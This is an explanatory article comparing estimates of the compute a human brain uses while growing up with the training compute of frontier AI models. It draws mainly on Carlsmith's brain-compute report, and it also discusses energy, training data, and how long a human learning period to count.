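# Human lifetime learning compute compared with the training compute of frontier AI models

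## The two quantities and why people compare them

Human lifetime learning compute is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the work a person's brain does while they grow up. Training compute is the arithmetic computers carry out to produce one finished AI model. Both are counts of the same elementary operation, so one can be divided by the other. The most commonly quoted figure for a person is about 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and a large training run in 2026 takes around 10^26, roughly a hundred times as many.

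People use this ratio to argue about how much better the brain is at learning than current AI methods are. Whether the ratio supports those arguments depends on how each quantity is counted, and the human count is much less certain. A company could in principle log every operation its chips perform, but a brain's compute has to be estimated because nobody has observed a brain performing floating-point operations.

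### Operations, and operations per second

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Our World in Data, a statistics website, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. "Floating-point" describes how the computer stores the numbers, in a form similar to scientific notation. FLOPs measure the amount of computation, while its rate is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second.

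FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, so dividing the first by the second gives a time. A common estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and a large training run uses 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a brain would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to do as much computation as the training run. It is easy to misread this result as meaning that the model did 100 billion times as much computing as a brain does. The abbreviation "FLOPs" invites the mistake because the "s" can stand for a plural or for "per second". The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* recommends the two unambiguous forms.

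Multiplying a rate of computation by time gives the total. *Estimation*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an example. OpenAI reported that training a 2020 image model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can reach 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, real training runs achieve perhaps 30% of that peak, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying these figures gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

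Total compute does not depend on how fast the computation runs. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data center could have completed more than 20 runs of that size every month by December 2025. Each run would still have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

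Estimates in this area are rough. Epoch AI, for example, labels a training figure "likely" when it could plausibly be ten times too high or too low. People therefore state differences in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^24 and 10^26 are two orders of magnitude apart, a factor of 100.

### What there is to count in a brain and in a model

Brain cells called neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels down a long fibre to a synapse, the junction with another neuron, where it usually releases chemicals that make the second neuron more or less likely to fire. A good part of learning consists of changes at the synapses. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, according to Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which summarises an investigation for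 the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith concluded, mostly from the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything a brain does. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

A language model is a network of simple units. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. They are roughly comparable to synapses, but nobody knows how many parameters correspond to one synapse. The model processes text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

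Training has two stages, and training compute covers both. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts every parameter to make the correct token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and the parameters shift so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants in this second stage. For pretraining, doubling either the number of parameters or the number of tokens doubles the compute.

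Older comparisons between brains and computers considered only the rate of computation. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of AI, asked when hardware would match the brain's operations per second. Carlsmith's basic objection is that a computer also needs the right software. The Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, several hundred times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, but nobody had software that would make it do what a person does. In machine learning, the software is produced by training, which means running the system a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training. If training is the part that takes so much compute, the natural comparison is with the brain's own training period, childhood and youth.

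### The comparison in one line

Take 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and 10^9 seconds for growing up, which is about 32 years. Multiply them:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times the human total of 10^24 FLOP. Counting 20 years of learning instead of 32 lowers the human total by about a third, which is small compared with a factor of 100.

The figure of 10^26 is a fair round number for late 2026. According to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than that, including reinforcement learning. Some runs were larger. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Bhatia (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian translation of a New York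 Times article.

So training a frontier model now takes more compute than a person uses while growing up, though the reverse used to be true. Bhatia gives about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which is a two-hundredth of a human lifetime on the brain figure above. GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first ChatGPT, took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or two and a half lifetimes, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand lifetimes. A high enough estimate of the brain's compute would reverse this result. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, that estimate would have to exceed 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith finds most plausible from the brain's signalling.

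### Energy and data give different ratios

Part of the confusion about direction comes from energy, where the brain has a well-known advantage. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, it uses 2 × 10^10 joules (about 5,600 kilowatt-hours). OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Epoch AI's formula for the power draw of such a cluster includes the servers and cooling as well as the chips. For 100,000 chips at 700 watts each, the rating of Nvidia's older H100, it gives about 138 megawatts. At that rate, the cluster would use as much energy in under two and a half minutes as a brain uses in 32 years.

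The brain's 20-watt power draw is a fact about hardware and only indirectly about learning. A single H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, the same as the common estimate for the brain, but it draws 35 times as much power. A chip that did the same arithmetic on a tenth of the electricity would reduce the energy needed for training without changing the total FLOP. The brain's low power use therefore doesn't show that it does little computing.

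People also compare training data, which is a separate quantity from compute. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. The model therefore gets more than 100,000 times as many words, a much larger gap than a compute ratio of 100. Sceptics about AI often cite this comparison. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a critical piece on a Wellesley College website, contrasts language models with the writer's four-month-old child, who will learn to speak from fewer than 100 million "tokens", and takes this as a reason to doubt that human-level AI is near.

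But the answer depends heavily on what counts as data, since children also see. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* includes a rough calculation of how much visual data they receive. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and each carries around 10 bits a second, a rate based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas. The second eye mostly repeats the first, so it adds only a fifth. Over the 2 × 10^8 seconds that a child spends awake by the age of 12, this comes to about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. The largest openly documented text collections have around 4 × 10^13 tokens, and at roughly 4 bits of real information per token they hold 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun assumed a faster rate per fibre and a smaller text collection, and extending his calculation to age 12 gives a ratio of about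 170.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, was not persuaded that the visual stream explains much. People blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, end up about as capable as everyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. This seems a strong argument against treating raw sensory bits as the human equivalent of a training set. Counting only words is inadequate too, because a blind child still learns a great deal by touch and by acting on things. People compare compute partly because it has, at least in principle, a unit that fits both humans and models, while data has no agreed unit that does.

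### What people hope to learn from the ratio

People are interested in the compute ratio because human brains show that adult competence can be learned. If a computer could reproduce everything a brain does from birth to educated adulthood with 10^24 FLOP, then some learning procedure can produce an educated adult's abilities with that much compute. Suppose current methods use 10^26 FLOP and the resulting model still cannot do some of what the adult can. Then there is a procedure for learning those abilities that needs at most a hundredth of the compute, and researchers might find it.

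The words "at least" are needed because the brain might show that 10^24 FLOP is enough for learning without showing that learning requires that much. Carlsmith compares estimating from the brain to planning a bridge by looking at the only bridge in town. Counting its bricks (or working out how many bricks would do the job of its steel) can show a builder that 100,000 are enough, but not that 90,000 are too few. The argument is weaker at the clause about what the model still cannot do, because a frontier model of 2026 can also do many things that no single adult can, and it is not obvious how to weigh these abilities against the missing ones.

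If training a very capable system could take a hundred or a thousand times less compute, plans to control dangerous AI by monitoring the largest data centers would work only for a limited time. backslashN raised this concern in response to Anthropic's figure of 10^26, which was lower than some people had assumed, because international agreements that rely on monitoring big clusters work less well if smaller, unmonitored ones are enough. Byrnes goes much further, guessing that AI with human ability and human speed will need only something like "one consumer gaming GPU", both to train from scratch and to run. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues against him that most known ways of learning from fewer examples require extra computation per example, and that training compute will probably stay at least three orders of magnitude beyond today's best consumer GPU.

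The essay treats Byrnes's guess largely as an inference from how few examples people need, but Byrnes replied that he expects the requirement to be low mainly because of his estimate of how much computing the brain does.

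## How many operations per second the brain performs

Byrnes estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated about 10^21 in 2015, ten million times more. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) explains at book length the reasoning behind the common figure of 10^15. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts, many of them neuroscientists, and warns that they may lean towards low estimates.

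Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a typical brain can do, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. The computer could work quite differently inside, so his figure is not a count of what the brain literally computes. He also avoids calling it the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, because some people use that word for the least arithmetic that would do the job and others for the arithmetic needed to do it the way the brain does, which could be far more. So "the brain performs 10^15 operations per second" is a loose way of saying that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match it.

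### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes those signals. A model that reproduces the signals can therefore leave out most of the chemistry inside each cell and still do what the brain does.

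The main operation to count is a spike arriving at a synapse. How often this happens at each synapse is harder to establish than the number of synapses. From the energy that each spike uses, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings that show faster firing may have missed the many neurons that rarely fire. Many older estimates assumed roughly 100 spikes per second, a rate that some neurons can reach but that the brain does not have enough energy to sustain as an average. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

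He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. One FLOP is enough if a spike simply raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, since a computer can do that with one addition. In a real neuron the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds as channels in the membrane open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for this. The allowance of 100 covers it with room to spare. The two ends of the range are then:

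10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes/s × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 spike/s × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith expects the cost of learning to fit within the same range.

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to check every neuron at every small step of time, whether or not a spike has just arrived. The cost depends on how detailed the model of a neuron is. Carlsmith gives these examples:

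| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that imitate many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model: tracks the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to a very detailed simulated neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | about 10^21 |

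He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model already has more detail than necessary, so he uses 10^13 to 10^17 for firing as well. He reached this range by starting from a simple default and adding a margin, so its match with the range for synapses is not independent confirmation. The Izhikevich figure may also be too low. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts that model at 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond when it runs coarsely, but at hundreds or thousands when it has to be accurate. At 1,000, it needs about as much compute as Hodgkin–Huxley.

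The evidence that simple neuron models are good enough is mixed. In one test that Carlsmith cites, a simple model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex, and 82% for another type of neuron. Many such tests use neurons in a dish, and experimenters often inject current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions have to be. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation, which someone could do quite well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

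Brain cells also communicate in slower ways, which Carlsmith expects to add little to the brain's total computation. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that drift through the space between cells, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it less likely that glia do most of the brain's computing.

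The estimate depends heavily on counting a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives. If a simulation had to update every synapse every millisecond, the total would be at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering problem with present hardware. That seems right for a synapse whose strength is not changing, but less obviously so for one that is changing during learning.

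### Scaling up from vision

In the functional method, Carlsmith takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do, finds how many FLOP/s the computer uses to do it, and scales that up to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter.

Neuroscientists understand the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, better than almost any other neural circuit. Moravec modelled the retina as detecting edges and motion, and he knew from his work on robot vision that each detection takes about 100 calculations. With a million nerve fibres leaving the eye and ten detections per fibre per second, the retina needs 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses neurons, weight or synapses. This gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for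 the whole brain.

Estimates based on more recent neural networks are much higher than Moravec's. Researchers have trained these networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send in response to natural images. Scaling them up, Carlsmith roughly estimates that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. Part of the difference is that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light, but Carlsmith doubts that these extra functions explain a factor of 10,000 or more. Moravec estimated the compute needed to do the retina's job, while the networks reproduce the output of its cells, which may take far more compute. The retina is also not very representative of the brain, since it probably changes much less with experience.

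The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is a more typical sample of the brain, but its function is harder to define. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. A person can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For the middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that recognition as good as a person's would take 100 times more compute, and that it uses 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

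Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and the share of the cortex is especially hard to defend. When researchers recorded from 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the picture shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. The other half were presumably responding to something else, or to the picture in a way the researchers could not detect. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not far too low.

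### What energy and communication can tell us

The limit method starts from the brain's power supply. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for at most:

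20 J/s ÷ (3 × 10^-21 J per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

Ordinary arithmetic erases information, because nobody can tell from the answer 8 whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. If each operation erased a single bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10^21 FLOP/s for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and about 10^19 FLOP/s for today's multiplier circuits.

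This ceiling is not strict, because a brain does not have to use operations that erase bits as FLOPs do, and in theory a machine can perform very complicated computations with very few erasures. Most of the experts whose views Carlsmith reports on this point were still confident that the brain needs far fewer FLOP/s than the ceiling, partly because biological hardware wastes so much energy. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the physical minimum. If the whole brain is that wasteful, its 20 watts are enough for roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. This is close to the range from counting spikes, but the comparison is only suggestive because a bit is not a FLOP.

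The communication method compares how much information the brain and a computer can move. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised on the project, thought the brain's capacity looked no better than that of a V100 chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, used a standard test of how many links per second a computer can follow through a random network. It counted each spike through a synapse as one link, which gave 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

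The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. Each assumes that the brain balances communication against computation in the same way as a particular machine, but engineers chose that machine's balance for other purposes. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and gave both little weight.

Taken together, the methods led Carlsmith to favour 10^15 FLOP/s, with only a small chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21. In an appendix, he gives probabilities for the compute needed to run the type of brain model that best fits the evidence from spikes and synapses, and his median is also around 10^15. He keeps these estimates separate from the minimum compute required, because that depends on how efficient the best possible software could be.

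### The case for a higher figure

Dendrites provide the best argument for a higher figure. Simple models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body, which adds them up. Real dendrites also process their inputs, and a branch can produce a spike of its own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions in dendrites, which raised his upper estimate to 10^19 calculations per second.

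In a 2020 experiment that Carlsmith discusses, David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, using about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate the single neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the team removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the difficulty seems to come from what these receptors do in the dendrites.

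I would not want to read 2 × 10^21 as the cost of a brain, though, and neither does Carlsmith.

Beniaguev's team expected that a smaller network might work, since they had searched only some of the possible designs. Their network also ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated, so one large simplification had already worked. The amount of computation needed to predict something is also a poor guide to what that thing can compute. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do the computations a supercomputer does. Beniaguev's team proposed a fairer test, teaching a real neuron a task thought to need a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits.

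Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and then an adviser on the project, offered a more general reason to think that dendrites add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one final 10-FLOP operation, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP operation before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more of these branch operations than inputs, and Carlsmith calculates that dendrites can raise the total by a factor of 11 at most.

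But this argument depends on the model already processing every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts operations only for spikes, and a neuron with 1,000 inputs, each spiking once per second, receives on average one spike per millisecond. If a computer had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, the count could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Dendrites are therefore a good reason to take estimates well above 10^15 operations per second seriously, though the evidence for one as high as 10^21 is thin.

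Dettmers's estimate of 1.075 × 10^21 operations per second also includes possible computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. This is about the most 8-bit operations per second that the Landauer limit allows on 20 watts. If the brain performed that many ordinary operations, it would be working at almost perfect physical efficiency, but Laughlin's figures imply that nerve cells are at least 100,000 times less efficient than that. The number makes more sense as an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to simulate neurons in great detail.

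Brain emulation, the attempt to copy a brain's workings in software, produces the highest estimates. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causes and effects, a stricter standard than doing the same tasks. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules. Attendees at a workshop on emulation mostly expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

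They consider two cases. The less demanding one uses very simple neurons, and the other divides each neuron into five compartments, with a Hodgkin–Huxley model in each and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They conclude that simulating a human brain would need a large cluster, but not one more powerful than xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Much of the computation comes from updating every synapse, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^18 to 10^19 updates a second. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive, as Carlsmith assumes, would cut the total by several orders of magnitude. The five-compartment neurons would still need constant updates, which would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, based on his estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s for one compartment in every neuron.

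Even the more complex of these emulations could not form new memories, because Zanichelli and colleagues leave out long-term changes at synapses. That is a serious omission for anyone interested in learning, and including these changes could require more computing power. But the failures of emulation so far don't show that brains need enormous computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but their models still reproduce only some of its behaviour. A modern graphics chip has more than enough FLOP/s for the worm, but researchers lack data on how its neurons respond to one another.

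### The case for a lower figure

Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 falls within Carlsmith's range, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. The most persuasive argument for a lower figure is that the mechanistic method can greatly overestimate the computing power of a machine we don't understand. For example, a V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can actually perform only about 10^14. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because transistors are the wrong level at which to count operations.

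Neuroscientists could easily be making the same mistake with synapses. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in it, the techniques did not reveal how it processes information. But Carlsmith notes that a model built at the wrong level might also leave out something essential, in which case his budget would be too small.

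Noise is a more specific reason to expect savings. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity, which a digital computer could store once. Recordings offer some support for this. In one study that Carlsmith cites, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers describe most of it. A program that tracked those numbers might need far less computing than one that tracked every cell. But animals in experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and richer tasks might reveal more dimensions. Even if ten numbers are enough, it is unclear how much computing it takes to update them. Carlsmith put this question at the top of his list for further research, and a good answer could lower the estimate substantially.

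A weaker argument is that a thinking machine could do without the equivalent of large parts of the brain. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have nearly normal intelligence. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's weight and less than a tenth of its energy use, so leaving it out may reduce the computing by much less than 80%, and even an 80% reduction would be less than one order of magnitude. Carlsmith adds that some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, probably depend on the cerebellum. In a study of patients who had surgery to remove or disconnect half the brain because of severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 cases, but a hemisphere that causes such seizures may not have been contributing much beforehand.

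Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers can escape. It had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit it inside a skull, and encode the plans in a small genome. Carlsmith thinks that much of the brain's activity may be a way of coping with these limits, and that a computer could skip it. But natural selection also strongly favoured efficiency. One study found that cells build proteins using only about ten times the Landauer minimum energy per operation, which is far better than any supercomputer. Nerve signalling seems to be much less efficient than that, but the example is a reason not to assume that biology computes inefficiently.

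### Whether FLOP/s is the right unit

Some critics object to estimating the brain's operations per second because a brain is not a digital computer. It has no central clock, its signals are partly continuous and partly random, and it stores information in the same place where it processes it. Sarpeshkar points out that an analog circuit can add two numbers with a single wire, because currents flowing into the wire combine, while a digital computer has to perform an operation. A neuron's membrane adds currents in much the same way, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain counts arithmetic that happens just because currents combine.

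This objection refutes the claim that the brain performs 10^15 floating-point operations per second. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's claim, which is only that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks. If the brain relies on physical processes that are easy for cells but take many operations to reproduce on digital chips, the required number is higher, but it still exists. Digital chips may be an inefficient way to do the brain's tasks, but that is acceptable in a comparison with AI training, because AI models run on the same kind of chips.

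Precision is a smaller problem. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, while one study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Zanichelli and colleagues count 16-bit operations instead. A chip can usually do more operations per second with shorter numbers, but the difference is small compared with the range of estimates, from 10^13 to 10^17.

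Memory is a more serious difficulty, because the number of FLOP a simulation needs depends partly on how much memory the computer has. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a network the size of a human brain. Storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every time step. This took more operations but less memory. Carlsmith deals with this difficulty by assuming that memory and communication are plentiful enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

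That assumption is becoming less true of real machines. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, with today's El Capitan, which has about 42,000 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. They conclude that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take 1,250 of them. A chip that matches the brain estimate in FLOP/s, as the H100 does at its peak, may therefore still have far too little memory to run anything like a brain, even if the total number of operations is right.

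## From a rate to a lifetime total

Anyone who has settled on a rate for the brain needs only one more number to get a lifetime total, which is how long to count. The usual choice of 10^9 seconds is popular mostly because it is round. At 10^15 FLOP/s, different lengths of time give these totals:

| Years counted | Seconds | FLOP, all hours | FLOP, waking hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.7 × 10^8 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
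| 20 | 6.3 × 10^8 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| 30 | 9.5 × 10^8 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 32 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

The last column assumes eight hours of sleep a night, but children sleep longer. If a child has been awake for 2 × 10^8 seconds by the age of 12, as in the estimate of visual data above, the waking total at 18 is only about 3.3 × 10^23. So the choice of which years and hours to count changes the result by about a factor of three, while Carlsmith's range for the brain changes it by a factor of 10,000.

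Whether to count sleep depends on what the total is for. Waking hours are a better measure of experience, because a sleeping child takes in very little. But neurons keep firing during sleep. In the animal recordings that Carlsmith cites on dendrites, the branches still produced spikes five times as often as the cell bodies during deep, slow-wave sleep. Sleep also seems to help people keep what they learned during the day. A training program that goes back over old data is still using compute, so it seems right to include sleep when comparing a lifetime with a training run.

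### When growing up ends

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that an intelligent person takes a billion seconds to get from infancy to peak productivity. (Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and TAI stands for "transformative AI".) She notes that counting from conception would make no real difference, since it would add only about 2%.

A recent study of brain wiring also found a boundary at the same age. *Scientists identify five ages of the human brain over a lifetime* (Lewsey, 2025) describes how Alexa Mousley and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared scans of 3,802 people aged zero to ninety. The scans trace connections by tracking how water moves through brain tissue. On average, the pattern of change in the wiring shifted at around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83, with the biggest shift at 32. Through adolescence and the twenties, short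 paths increasingly linked the brain's regions, which the researchers describe as growing efficiency. The wiring then stayed fairly stable for three decades.

This is weak support for counting 32 years of learning. Mousley limits the claim to neural architecture, and the scans don't measure what anyone has learned. An 18-year-old can already hold a conversation, drive a car and pass exams, while a surgeon may still be in training at 32, and people keep learning all their lives. The sensible end point depends on which ability the model is supposed to match. For the everyday language of a 12-year-old, the total would be about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting to age 64 would only double the usual figure.

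### A child's brain at an adult's rate

Multiplying one rate by 30 years ignores the differences between a newborn's brain and an adult's. Babies make more synapses than they keep. During childhood the brain prunes the surplus, and the more active synapses tend to survive, while the volume of grey and white matter grows rapidly. A young child's brain also uses a much larger share of the body's energy than an adult's does, partly because the rest of the child's body is small.

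More synapses would mean more operations if each one received as many spikes as before. But the synapses that disappear tend to be the less active ones, and Carlsmith's method counts spikes, so the extra synapses should add less computation than their number suggests. Even a large difference in the childhood rate would change the total fairly little. If the brain ran at twice the adult rate for the first ten years, 30 years of development would count as 40, and the total would rise by a third. At half the adult rate, the total would fall by a sixth.

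### What learning adds

Training an artificial network takes about three times as many FLOP as running it on the same data. Running it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds about four more, because the program also has to carry the error back through every layer and calculate an adjustment for every parameter. If 10^15 FLOP/s covered only the running of a brain whose synapses never changed, accounting for learning in a similar way would raise the lifetime total from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

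The figure may already include the extra compute for learning, however. Carlsmith points out that learning new tasks is one of the things a brain can do, so any estimate of the compute needed to match the brain has to include it. He expects learning to fit within the 100 FLOP per spike that he allows at most. Under the simplest models of learning, called Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives every synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps to stop new memories from overwriting old ones. Very roughly, that takes 2 to 30 times as much compute as running a network with one number per synapse.

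For gradient descent, the method behind most AI training, he gives a factor of about two instead of three, because he counts the backward step as using as much compute as the forward one. Three of the neuroscientists he consulted favoured a similar figure for the brain.

Some physical evidence suggests that learning takes little compute. Adult humans seem to grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and adult mice in one study lost and regrew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses form, over two weeks. These changes are extremely rare compared with the 10^14 or so spikes that reach synapses every second. By Lennie's estimates, ordinary signalling also takes more than half of the energy used in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. If compute were proportional to energy use, adding learning would less than double the total. Carlsmith calls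 this inference very naive, since a process that uses little energy can still take many operations to model.

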